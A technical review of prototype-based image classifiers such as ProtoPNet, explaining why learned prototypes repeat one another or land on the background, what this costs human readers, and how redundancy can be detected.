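# Redundant and off-target concepts in part-based image explanations: finding and reducing them

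## How part-based explanations work and the two ways they fail

An image classifier assigns a label to a photograph, such as the species of a bird. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, whose internal values mean little to people. Some methods explain a network's decisions after it has been trained. Others, including part-based explanations, build the explanation into the network, so that the values a user sees are the ones that produce the label. A part-based network compares regions of the photograph with a set of learned examples, each of which should represent one visible part, such as a beak or a wing bar. It then adds up the matches to choose a label.

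The best-known design is ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, which Chen, Li and colleagues first described in 2018 in *This Looks Like That*, published in 2019. Many variants followed. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers on such networks and concluded that the main open problem is the number and quality of the learned parts. Two complaints recur in that literature: several learned parts mark the same spot, and others mark the background or the edge of the object.

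### One photograph through ProtoPNet

Chen and colleagues work through a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow from CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The network has to pick one of these species for the photograph.

The photograph, cropped to the bird and resized to 224 by 224 pixels, first passes through the backbone. The backbone is a standard convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, with two small layers added. It outputs a 7 by 7 grid. Each of the 49 grid cells corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square of the photograph and holds a local feature vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version.

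Next come the prototypes. A prototype is a vector of the same length as a local feature vector, and ProtoPNet has ten of them for each species, 2,000 in all. Prototypes are one sort of concept vector, the general term for a learned vector that a network compares with local features and that should stand for one visual concept. For each prototype the network computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 local feature vectors and turns it into a similarity:

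similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. The similarity is high only for very close matches. With ε = 0.0001, for example, it is about 9.2 for a perfect match, 3.9 at d² = 0.02, 1.5 at d² = 0.3, and 0.2 at d² = 4.

The 49 similarities for one prototype form its activation map, which is enlarged to the size of the photograph to make the heatmap that a user sees. For its decision, however, the network uses only the largest of the 49 values. In the sparrow photograph, a prototype for the head of a clay-colored sparrow has its highest similarity, 3.954, in the upper right of the grid. A prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar species, reaches only 1.447. By the similarity formula, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

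Finally, the network computes a score for each species as a weighted sum of all 2,000 maxima. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. The softmax function converts the 200 scores into probabilities. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues show a head prototype with a similarity of 6.499 and a wing prototype with a similarity of 4.392. With weights of 1, these two prototypes would add 10.891 to the woodpecker's score.

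### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Nobody tells the network where the beak is. Training uses only the species label of each photograph, and it starts by adjusting the backbone and the prototypes together to minimize a sum of three terms:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ · cluster + λ₂ · separation

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, which grows when the network gives the correct species a low probability. The cluster loss is the smallest squared distance between any local feature vector of a training photograph and any prototype of its species, averaged over all photographs. Minimizing it pulls at least one local feature vector in each photograph and at least one prototype of the correct species closer together. The separation loss is the same calculation with the prototypes of all other species and a minus sign in front, so minimizing it pushes those prototypes and the photograph's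 feature vectors apart. The factors λ₁ and λ₂ weight the cluster and separation losses. None of the three losses compares prototypes of the same species with each other or includes information about where the bird ends.

At this point a prototype is a list of numbers with no picture attached. Chen and colleagues therefore project each prototype, replacing it with the nearest local feature vector from any training photograph of the same species. The prototype now matches the features of an actual patch, which a user can look at. To show the patch, they enlarge the prototype's activation map on the source photograph and take the smallest rectangle around the pixels in the top 5% of activation.

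Moving the prototypes could change the network's decisions, but Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much the scores can shift. If the prototypes move only a little, with the allowed movement set by a number δ between 0 and 1, the correct species' score falls by at most m′ · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m′ is the number of prototypes per species. Any other species' score rises by at most the same amount. A correct prediction therefore stays the same if the top species leads the second by at least twice that amount. With ten prototypes per species, the required lead is roughly 14 to 16 points, depending on δ, so the guarantee covers only decisions with a wide margin.

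In the last step, the network keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and relearns the weights of the sum, with a penalty that drives the −0.5 weights towards zero. This is meant to make the score depend mostly on what the bird resembles rather than on what it doesn't. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) found that, as a side effect, the step makes some weights negative for a prototype's own species, so that a strong match counts against the species it should support.

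On cropped CUB photographs, ProtoPNet reached 76.1% to 80.2% accuracy, depending on the backbone, and was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same backbone without prototypes. Researchers have since replaced many of its components. For example, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues replace the distance with a similarity based on the angle between vectors, which makes training much less sensitive to its settings.

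### Part discovery and concept bottleneck models

Part discovery methods and concept bottleneck models differ from ProtoPNet mainly in where their concepts come from. Part discovery methods learn to divide an object into parts without part labels. As *PDiscoFormer* (2024) describes them, they look for a small number of parts shared by all classes, typically about eight, and produce one map for each part and usually one for the background. ProtoPNet instead gives every class its own prototypes. A concept bottleneck model (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020) first predicts named concepts such as "black bill" and then derives the class from them, so a person can correct a wrong concept and see the class change. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, call this supervised concept learning, because people have to supply the concept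 labels. All three designs place a set of intermediate scores between the backbone and the decision, and each score should stand for one recognizable thing. They also share the same faults. *PDiscoNet* (2023) shows a comparison in which an earlier part discovery method put only one of its eight parts on the object, and none when it had sixteen. Sinha and Zhang cite work in which the heatmaps of named concepts include background noise.

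### Redundant concepts

A concept is redundant when it adds no evidence of its own because another concept of the same class marks the same region or feature. Redundancy can arise in several ways, and a check that detects one may miss the others.

The simplest case of redundancy is two prototypes that are nearly identical vectors. Their distances to any local feature vector are almost equal, and so are their activation maps on every photograph. Projection can even send both to the same training patch. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) therefore lists the number of unique prototypes, alongside the total number, as a measure of an explanation's size.

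Prototypes with different vectors can still mark the same place, because each keeps only its best location and nothing prevents those locations from falling in the same grid cell. *OPAL* (2026) calls this spatial prototype collapse, which is complete when all the prototypes of a class peak in a single cell. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), unconstrained prototypes drift towards the most discriminative region of the object.

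Lin and Wright (2026) point out in *Diverse by Design* that two "wing" prototypes may capture different things, such as the wing tip and the wing bar, in which case neither is redundant. Even two prototypes that match the same cell may not be redundant, since one could respond to a color there and the other to a texture. The heatmap shows where a match occurred but not which property matched.

Models with named concepts add a third possibility, different names for one feature. Some of these names are synonyms. *ConceptBasis* (2026), which uses a language model to propose the vocabulary, removed "ornamental" because "decorative" was already on the list. If both words had stayed, they would have become separate concepts, and the method's training would have pushed their vectors apart even though they describe one property. The two concepts would then have looked distinct in a comparison of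 their vectors.

Concepts named for different parts can also rest on the same evidence. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained concept bottleneck models whose features each depend on one small image patch, which let them trace every concept score back to its source. Scores for body, wing and tail concepts often came from the head. This can happen because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a model that can identify the species from the head can also predict the color of the tail.

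### Off-target concepts

An off-target concept is one whose activation falls mainly on the background or along the object's outline instead of on one of its parts. Background activation is easy to recognize in a heatmap, as when the prototype for a water bird highlights the water. Chen and colleagues found such prototypes in ProtoPNet and proposed a rule for pruning them automatically.

Activation along the outline is harder to judge. The bright band lies partly on the bird and partly off it, and a user may take it for the edge of a wing or the curve of a neck. It could reflect the bird's shape, which is information about the species, or the contrast between plumage and sky, which is not. A 7 by 7 grid cannot fully separate the two, because a cell on the boundary covers both bird and background.

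Activation can also scatter. The map may peak on the wing but still spread thinly across the branches behind it. Because only the peak enters the class score, the network can classify such a photograph as well as any other, but the heatmap doesn't single out a part for the user. Lin and Wright show this in their own model, which they designed to keep prototypes apart. Without extra training on foreground masks (maps that mark which pixels belong to the object), its activation spread into the background.

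### A close look at ProtoPNet's prototypes

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) show what these faults look like in practice. They trained ProtoPNet on CUB and on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 everyday object classes, and inspected all ten prototypes of selected classes. They wanted each prototype to correspond to something a person can name, differ from the others, hold up when the photograph is rotated or cropped, and matter for the task. They gave contours and background colors as examples of prototypes too vague to meet the first requirement.

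For the western grebe, a water bird with a long white neck, five of the ten prototypes (numbers 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) showed the neck. The red-breasted merganser had two neck prototypes and two background prototypes, and some of the repeats came from the same training photograph. Among the ten snowmobile prototypes, three showed skis, three showed the surroundings and two showed the whole vehicle. These repeated and background prototypes were not apparent from test accuracy, which was 75.9% on CUB, about normal for ProtoPNet, and 97.0% on ImageNet-30.

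What a prototype shows in a photograph is open to dispute, so Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also rendered scenes of simple 3D shapes, where the correct parts are known. In one version, each of the three classes had three shapes, some of which also appeared in other classes. ProtoPNet again learned repeated prototypes, and for one class every prototype sat on the background, yet accuracy stayed high. In an easier version, each class had two shapes that no other class shared, and ProtoPNet could learn two prototypes per class. No prototypes sat on the background this time, but the two prototypes for each class were alike, because one shape was enough to identify the class and the other went unused.

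Their user study is less conclusive. Fifteen people saw prototypes from ten ImageNet-30 classes and named the class correctly 98% of the time, but they found only 27% of the prototypes fully useful for this task. The results on redundancy were unclear. The researchers concede that participants may have marked a prototype as non-redundant simply because it made no sense to them.

Inspecting hand-picked classes shows that the faults occur but gives little evidence of how often. The newer examples in Lin and Wright have the same limitation. They show a ProtoPNet class with six of ten prototypes on nearly identical wing patterns, and an American goldfinch with five prototypes on the background, but they chose these cases to motivate their own method. Measuring the rate requires checking thousands of prototypes on thousands of photographs, in a dataset that records where the parts are.

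### Why CUB became the usual test

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (CUB), by Wah, Branson and colleagues, records where the parts of each bird are, using the same 15 parts for all 200 species. Five online workers per photograph clicked on the parts, and the dataset stores each part's median position and whether it is visible. A program can therefore take the peak of an activation map, look up which parts lie close to it, and do the same for every other photograph of the species. Huang and colleagues base their evaluation on this idea, drawing a box of fixed size around the peak and listing the annotated parts inside. Some copies of the dataset, for instance on Hugging Face, also include a foreground mask for every photograph, which can be used to measure how much of a heatmap lies off the bird.

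The task also suits part-based explanations because many sparrow species are hard to tell apart, even for expert bird watchers, so a classifier has to rely on details of particular parts. CUB comes with 312 yes-or-no attributes, most of which describe the color, pattern or shape of one part. These attributes made it the standard image benchmark for concept bottleneck models too.

The annotations have limits that affect every result based on them. Each part is marked by a single point, so the data cannot separate a wing tip from a wing bar. Only one worker labeled the attributes in each photograph. Most concept bottleneck models train on a cleaned version, in which a majority vote gives every photograph of a species the same labels. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the original annotations for only about 82% of the image–concept pairs. Caltech, which hosts the dataset,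 also warns that some of the photographs appear in ImageNet, so the training data of an ImageNet backbone may include part of the test set.

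## Why concepts repeat or leave the object, and what it costs the reader

Prototypes can repeat or leave the object even when ProtoPNet's training works as designed. The losses favor prototypes that match photographs of their own species and no others. Ten near-copies of a wing prototype can meet that condition, and so can a prototype that matches the sea behind an albatross.

### What the training losses leave open

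For each training photograph, the cluster loss compares the ten prototypes of the correct species with 49 grid cells and keeps only the smallest of the 490 squared distances. If one prototype matches the wing at a squared distance of 0.1 and the other nine match nothing, the loss is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if all ten match the wing at that distance, or if they match ten different parts at that distance. The loss therefore does not depend on whether the prototypes differ from one another. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also observes that this kind of training does not guarantee diverse prototypes within a class.

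The cluster loss pulls on only the nearest prototype, so it does not explain why the others end up in the same place. Cross-entropy can. While ProtoPNet trains its prototypes, their weights stay at the starting values of 1 and −0.5. If the network gives the correct species a probability p, raising the similarity of any one of that species' prototypes lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of

1 · (1 − p) + 0.5 · (1 − p) = 1.5 · (1 − p)

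per point of similarity. The rate is the same for all ten prototypes, with no discount for a region that another prototype already covers. Each prototype therefore gains most from the patch that best sets the species apart, which may well be the same patch for several of them. The prototypes start from different random values, and this is probably the main reason why they do not all end up there.

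Once two prototypes of a species coincide, cross-entropy cannot separate them, because they match the same cell, have the same weights and receive the same update. *DDCL* (2026) proves a similar result for deep clustering, in which a network groups data without labels. Coinciding prototypes stay together under one of the losses it analyzes, but the smallest gap between them grows under another, so whether duplicates are permanent depends on the loss.

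Training the backbone and prototypes together may also cause repetition. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) traced repeated prototypes to this joint training in self-supervised learning, which uses no labels. The repetition began early, and updating the backbone and prototypes separately kept the prototypes more diverse. ProtoPNet also trains them together, but with class labels, so the finding may not apply to it.

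Sinhamahapatra and colleagues suggest that prototypes may repeat simply because ten per class is too many. This cannot be the whole explanation, because prototypes repeated in their rendered scenes even with two per class.

The same losses explain how a prototype can come to match the background instead of the bird. Some of the 49 cells cover water, sky or branches, and the cluster loss does not distinguish them from cells on the bird. If most photographs of a species show open water, a water prototype will have a close match in nearly all of them. A wing prototype may match less closely, since wings can be folded, spread or hidden. The separation loss and cross-entropy penalize the water prototype only to the extent that other species also appear over water, and most of the 200 species in CUB do not. A vision transformer is a type of backbone that mixes information among all patches, so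 its background cells can even carry evidence about the bird.

### The neural-collapse argument

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* calls repetition a "geometric inevitability" of training with cross-entropy. Its argument rests on neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. When training continues long after a network has learned to classify its training images, the features of each class move towards their mean, and the class means move apart until every pair forms the same angle.

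Let μ be the mean feature vector of a class and Σ the covariance of the features within the class, which measures how much they vary. The argument then has three steps:

1. As training goes on, Σ → 0, so every local feature vector in every photograph of the class approaches μ.
2. A prototype scores highest when it lies close to these vectors, so each of the class's prototypes also approaches μ.
3. The matrix with the ten prototypes as its columns approaches rank 1, which means that ten prototypes carry no more information than one.

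According to the paper, adding a penalty for similar prototypes does not solve the problem, because the cross-entropy loss eventually outweighs it. The paper's model instead forces the concept vectors of a class to be at right angles to each other.

The first step is the doubtful one. Neural collapse usually refers to the features that enter a network's last layer, which in a standard classifier are an average over all grid cells. The paper extends it to every cell, but the average can be constant across photographs while the cells differ from one another. For example, in a grid of two cells, the head cell might always hold the vector (3, 1) and the wing cell (1, 3). The average is then (2, 2) in every photograph, so the averaged features have collapsed completely, yet a head prototype at (3, 1) and a wing prototype at (1, 3) remain distinct and both match perfectly.

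ProtoPNet's last layer receives 2,000 maximum similarities, one per prototype, rather than an average over cells. Complete collapse at that point would mean that all photographs of a species produce the same 2,000 numbers. Ten different prototypes would also meet this condition if each matched equally well in every photograph.

The local features must still vary somewhat between cells, because the activation maps of the repeated prototypes that the paper sets out to explain peak in one small region. If the features collapsed completely, every cell would match every prototype of the species equally well, and the maps would be evenly bright across bird and background.

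Measurements of the prototypes are also evidence against complete collapse. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) compared all pairs of same-species prototypes in a ProtoPNet trained on CUB, which gave 45 pairs per species and 9,000 overall. It found 93 visually similar pairs, about 1%, and 63 pairs of identical prototypes. If all prototypes had shrunk to their class mean, nearly all 9,000 pairs would have been similar. But the count is a lower bound on repetition because it misses prototypes that have different vectors but mark the same place.

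It remains plausible that cross-entropy reduces the differences between the parts of a bird without removing them, which would make it easier for prototypes to converge. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* does not measure this reduction directly. Its main evidence is that the model performs worse without the right-angle constraint, which would be expected whatever caused the repetition. Tracking the distances between a class's prototypes from epoch to epoch would show when they converge. This could help identify the cause, since neural collapse occurs at the end of training and the joint-training effect at the beginning.

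### Trivial and support prototypes

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for background prototypes in particular. They start from the support vector machine, an older classifier that also compares new examples with stored ones. The stored examples, called support vectors, are the difficult cases close to the boundary between two classes. ProtoPNet's cluster and separation losses instead push prototypes as far from the boundary as possible while keeping them similar to their own class. Wang and colleagues call the results trivial prototypes, because they capture what is easy to learn about a class.

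When two species look alike but are photographed in different settings, the setting may be the easier pattern to learn. Wang and colleagues illustrated this with a model trained on five species: two albatrosses, two blackbirds and the parakeet auklet. Some trivial prototypes of both albatrosses marked the surface of the sea.

The sea distinguishes an albatross from a blackbird but not one albatross species from another. The separation loss should therefore discourage a sea prototype, since it also matches photographs of the wrong albatross species. Its small weight is a likely reason it doesn't. In the standard settings for trivial prototypes, the separation loss has a weight of 0.08 and the cluster loss a weight of 0.8, so a close match within the species counts for far more than a poor match with other species.

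Wang and colleagues add a closeness loss to obtain support prototypes, their term for prototypes near the boundary. For every pair of classes, the loss finds the two least similar prototypes and pulls them towards each other. A prototype of one albatross species then has to resemble those of the other while still helping to tell the two apart, which favors small differences in the birds themselves. In the five-species model, the support prototypes marked only parts of the bird, such as the head and belly.

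The full model, ST-ProtoPNet, has one branch for each kind of prototype and adds the two branches' scores. With a VGG19 backbone and cropped CUB photographs, it reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for ProtoPNet. A model with two trivial branches reached 81.8%, and one with two support branches reached 82.4%, so the two kinds of prototype seem to complement each other.

The evidence that support prototypes stay on the bird is mixed. On uncropped photographs, the share of activation inside the foreground mask was 48.7% for ProtoPNet, 63.1% for the new trivial prototypes and 63.9% for the support prototypes. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from changes that the trivial and support prototypes share, including a different similarity measure and a penalty for similar prototypes within a class.

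A second measure fits the explanation better. The average activation outside the bird, as a percentage of the average inside it, was 37.3% for ProtoPNet, 34.5% for the trivial prototypes and 28.7% for the support prototypes. But the support branch also gives the separation loss six times as much weight as the trivial branch. That alone could discourage prototypes of backgrounds that several species share, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of being close to the boundary.

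### One region counted six times

Suppose ProtoPNet identifies a bird using ten prototypes of the correct species, all with a weight of 1. Six of them match the same spot on the wing, each with a similarity of 2.0, and the other four match the head, breast, tail and feet, each with a similarity of 1.5.

| Region | Prototypes | Similarity of each | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 6 | 2.0 | 12 |
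| Head, breast, tail, feet | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | | 18 |

The ten matches listed in the explanation cover only five regions, and one of those regions accounts for two thirds of the score. A reader will naturally take the ten matches as ten separate reasons.

If a branch hides the wing, all six wing prototypes lose their match at once. If the next-best match for each has a similarity of 0.2, the score drops from 18 to 7.2. A reader who counts ten separate reasons would expect it to drop by only 2 points, the value of one reason.

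The repetition can also change the decision. Suppose another species has ten prototypes on ten different parts, each with a similarity of 1.7. Its total of 17 is lower than the first species' score, even though it matches the bird better everywhere except on the wing. ProtoPNet has no step that would count the wing only once. Relearning the weights at the end of training could reduce the imbalance, but that step does not specifically target repeated regions.

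The example assumes that hiding the wing removes the wing's evidence, but this may not happen with a transformer backbone. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) replaced the pixels of each explained region with the image's mean color, and a ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone kept 83.7% of the evidence it had attributed to those regions. At that rate, about 10 of the 12 wing points would remain, so covering the wing would no longer reveal that the six prototypes are redundant.

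The first problem for the reader is that repeated prototypes cover less of the bird. Six of the ten prototypes describe the same spot on the wing, which leaves four for the rest of the bird. Someone checking the identification against a field guide may learn a lot about the wing but nothing about the bill. The network also has less evidence to use when the wing is out of view.

Repetition also makes explanations longer without making them more informative, and readers can take in only a few matches at a time. If a display showed the four strongest matches in the example, all four would be on the wing. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, studied a version of ProtoPNet that estimates the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They judged its 65 prototypes to be far more than a clinician could reasonably look at. On average,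 four prototypes accounted for only 42% of the model's reasoning. After they removed small weights and trained the model further, four prototypes accounted for 80%. They did not report how much of the original spread of reasoning across prototypes came from repetition.

The most serious harm to the reader may be false corroboration. People trust a conclusion more when several independent observations support it, and six matches on the same wing look like six independent observations. If any one region misleads the network in one photograph out of five, six independent regions would all mislead it in about one photograph out of 15,600, whereas six prototypes on the same region would all mislead it in one out of five.

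Off-target prototypes cause a different problem. A match on the background may be a real reason for the network's decision, but it doesn't describe the bird, and the network may misclassify the bird against a different background. Showing such a prototype can still be useful. *Tell me why* (2025) describes a model in which one prototype responded to text in the photographs, such as signatures, which revealed a possible bias in the dataset. Hiding that prototype would have made the explanation look better but concealed the possible bias.

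### How people judged prototypes from seven methods

Experiments with people can test whether readers actually have these problems. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) compared seven methods on CUB, on a dataset of car models, and on seven ImageNet classes of cats, dogs and their relatives. Six were prototype networks. The seventh, ACE, groups similar image segments into concepts but does not classify images.

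The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, who had earned a perfect score on a qualification test. Two of every ten tasks checked their attention. The researchers outlined the area where activation exceeded 70% instead of using ProtoPNet's rectangles. They had found cases where the heatmap lay on the background but the rectangle around it also included part of the object, so a user would not have noticed that the heatmap missed the object.

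The study had three parts:

- **Prototypes.** Participants saw two prototypes from different methods and chose the one that better marked relevant parts of the subject and nothing else. In a second version with 1,304 pairs, they could also accept both or neither.
- **Similarity.** Participants saw prototypes next to the regions they had matched in a new photograph and judged whether the two showed the same thing. The version that allowed "both" or "none" had 1,984 pairs.
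- **Decisions.** Participants saw the ten strongest matches for a photograph, with their relative strengths and with numbers in place of class names. They then guessed which class the model had chosen. This part used 607 explanations.

The table gives the results, using the versions with "both" and "none" for the first two parts.

| Method | Main difference from ProtoPNet | Prototypes accepted | Matches judged similar | Decisions guessed |
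|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | Concept vectors of a class at right angles | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | Prototypes arranged in a decision tree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | Classes share prototypes | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | Pieces of a prototype can shift | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | Not a classifier | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |
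| SPARROW | Penalty for similar prototypes | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Participants rejected about a third of ProtoPNet's prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues present a prototype on an irrelevant background region as a clear example of one that people cannot interpret, and they told participants to prefer patches that showed only the subject. But they do not report how many of the rejected prototypes lay on the background.

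TesNet and SPARROW both push prototypes apart, yet TesNet came first in the first part and SPARROW last, so making prototypes different evidently does not always make them understandable. Every method did badly in the second part. Even for TesNet, people saw a resemblance in fewer than half of the matches, which undermines the basic claim that "this looks like that".

Even a model with many redundant prototypes could get the high scores seen in the third part. Participants saw a class number beside each match and were told that the model decides by how similar and how frequent the prototypes of a class are. If six of the ten matches carry the same number, that number is a good guess, whether the matches show six different parts or the same part six times.

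The researchers also used only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes led to the same decision as the full set. For ProtoPool, this was true of 12% of decisions on CUB. Even with 100 of its 202 prototypes, only 39% of decisions matched those of the full set.

Using only one prototype per class prevents repetition within a class, but the shorter explanation may be no easier to understand. While preparing their study, Davoodi and colleagues found that TesNet could reach about 88% accuracy on the ImageNet classes with only seven prototypes for seven classes. However, the prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched. The network can classify an image correctly if it is closer to the right prototype than to the other six, even if it is not close to any of them.

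### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Nicolson and colleagues tested their ultrasound model with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar. Each estimated the age of the fetus in 65 images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and its prototype explanation. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was not statistically significant, and four of the ten clinicians did worse with explanations than with estimates alone. Another clinician, whose average error fell by only 0.2 days, complained that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image".

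Confidence nevertheless rose at each stage, from 3.18 to 3.33 and then 3.39 on a five-point scale, while trust in the model and reliance on it did not change significantly. False corroboration could explain why confidence rose without a clear gain in accuracy. But by the last stage the clinicians were doing the task for the third time, and Nicolson and colleagues suggest that practice may account for some of the increase. Such experiments are rare in medicine. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype methods for medical images, found only one other study that tested the explanations with people, and it had two participants.

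Other experiments suggest that prototype explanations do little to help people notice mistakes. *EPIC* (2025) adds such explanations to already trained classifiers. Participants tended to accept the classifier's correct predictions on ImageNet and CUB but had trouble recognizing the wrong ones.

Tomczyk and colleagues found a stronger form of this in a pilot study with 33 people and four methods. Participants judged from an explanation whether the model was right. Those who saw explanations from the part discovery method PDiscoFormer answered "right" in 76.8% of trials. They accepted 77.6% of the correct predictions and 76.0% of the wrong ones, so the explanations barely helped them tell the two apart.

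In a second task, participants saw the evidence for four candidate species, with the names hidden, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Explanation | True species picked | Model's choice picked |
|---|---|---|
| Tomczyk and colleagues' model | 43.4% | 51.5% |
| Grad-CAM (heatmap only) | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT (prototypes) | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer (parts) | 25.3% | 33.3% |

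On the task of choosing the true species, the new model was significantly better only than PDiscoFormer. Its lead over Grad-CAM's plain heatmaps could easily be chance, and Grad-CAM did best when people judged whether a prediction was correct. For prototypes, the comparison with Davoodi's earlier study is more informative. Participants picked the model's choice in 46.5% of trials with ProtoViT, whereas Davoodi's participants guessed ProtoPNet's decisions 96.0% of the time. The models and tasks differ, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that the earlier participants succeeded by counting class numbers.

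These experiments compare whole methods, which differ in many ways besides repetition. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* comes closest to testing whether repetition misleads readers. It had 50 people rate, among other things, how distinct the marked regions were, and they preferred its model to ProtoPNet and TesNet. But ratings of distinctness don't measure whether people are misled. Measuring false corroboration would require showing people the same decisions with and without the repeated prototypes and comparing how often they accept the wrong ones.

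## Finding concepts that repeat one another

A program can look for repeated concepts by comparing learned vectors, heatmaps, annotated parts of the object or, where concepts have names, the meanings of those names. Comparing vectors comes first because it is quick and needs no photographs. The other tests need more data, but they can find repetition that the vectors do not show.

### Comparing the vectors

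There are two common ways to compare a pair of prototypes p and q:

Euclidean distance = ‖p − q‖

cosine similarity = (p · q) / (‖p‖ · ‖q‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Cosine similarity ignores length, so whether to use it or distance depends on how the network compares vectors. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) have a cosine similarity of 1. A network that compares angles treats them as the same prototype, but ProtoPNet compares distances and may match them to different patches.

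The pair counts in the previous section come from *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, which used Euclidean distance. It counted two prototypes as identical at a distance of 0, and as visually similar at a distance above 0 but below 0.15. The 63 identical pairs and 93 similar pairs therefore do not overlap, and together they make up 156 of the 9,000 same-species pairs, or 1.7%.

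That percentage makes the repetition look rarer than it is. Even if every species had one duplicated pair, those 200 pairs would be only 2.2% of the total. The 93 similar pairs alone involve 164 prototypes, about 8% of the 2,000 in the network.

The threshold is the main choice in this test. The researchers chose 0.15 because it fit what people perceive as similar, but that value applies only to their network. Distances depend on the scale of the features, and another backbone may produce features ten times as large. Anyone repeating the test has to look at pairs at several distances and decide at what distance they stop looking alike.

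Averaging the distances between prototypes avoids the need for a threshold. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) average the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) over pairs of prototypes from the same class. They include only prototypes that were among the five most active in at least one photograph of the class, since an explanation usually shows only a few. However, an average can hide a duplicate. If two of five prototypes are identical and all other pairs are at right angles, the average distance is still 0.9, compared with 1 if every pair were at right angles. Reporting the smallest distance as well would expose the duplicate.

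Some networks have no prototype vectors to compare. PIP-Net, one of the three networks that Schlinge and colleagues evaluated, treats each channel of the backbone's output as the activation map of one prototype. Tests for repeated concepts in such a network have to start with these maps.

### Why unlike vectors can mark the same spot

Suppose one prototype is (1, 0) and another is (0, 1). They are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Now suppose the grid cell on a bird's wing has the feature vector (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). Its cosine similarity to each prototype is about 0.71, and its squared distance from each, the measure ProtoPNet uses, is about 0.59. If no other cell matches either prototype better, both activation maps peak on the wing.

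Real feature vectors contain hundreds of numbers, which leaves plenty of room for the other cells to point elsewhere. A third number is enough to show this:

| Cell | Feature vector | Similarity to (1, 0, 0) | Similarity to (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Head | (0.50, 0.20, 0.84) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Branch | (0.10, 0.30, 0.95) | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Prototypes at right angles to one another can't all match the same cell strongly. The squared cosine similarities between the cell's feature vector and the prototypes add up to at most 1, so if ten prototypes match the cell equally well, each similarity is at most 0.32. But each prototype's map peaks at its best match in the photograph, even if that match is weak, so all ten maps can still peak at the same cell.

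*OPAL* provides a measured example. Its prototypes are fixed at right angles to one another and cannot move during training, so they would pass any comparison of vectors. To check where they peak, the paper defines a collapse score for each photograph:

collapse = 1 − (n − 1) / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of prototypes of the class and n is the number of different grid cells in which they peak. The score is 0 if every prototype has its own cell and 1 if they all share one.

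On CUB, with five prototypes per class, the model without competition between prototypes had an average collapse of 77.3%, or about 1.9 different cells for five prototypes. The full model, in which prototypes compete for each cell, had a collapse of 1.7%, or about 4.9 different cells.

Accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, the version without competition had a collapse of 93.2% but was slightly more accurate than the full model (93.2% against 92.8%). The same happened on a dataset of dog breeds alone.

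Researchers still use vectors alone as evidence against redundancy. *Beyond Shortcut Learning* (2026) describes a detector of forged faces with two sets of 128 prototypes, trained to be at right angles. The paper concludes that redundancy is minimal because the average absolute cosine similarity between different prototypes was 0.00019 in one set and 0.00047 in the other. These averages confirm that the training constraint worked, and they rule out widespread duplication. With 8,128 pairs in a set, an average of 0.00019 allows at most one identical pair. But the averages do not measure where on a face the prototypes respond.

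Conversely, two nearly identical prototype vectors can have heatmaps that peak in different places. This can happen if two cells match them almost equally well, because a small difference between the prototypes determines which cell matches each one best. Comparing the vectors would flag this pair as redundant even though the heatmaps look distinct.

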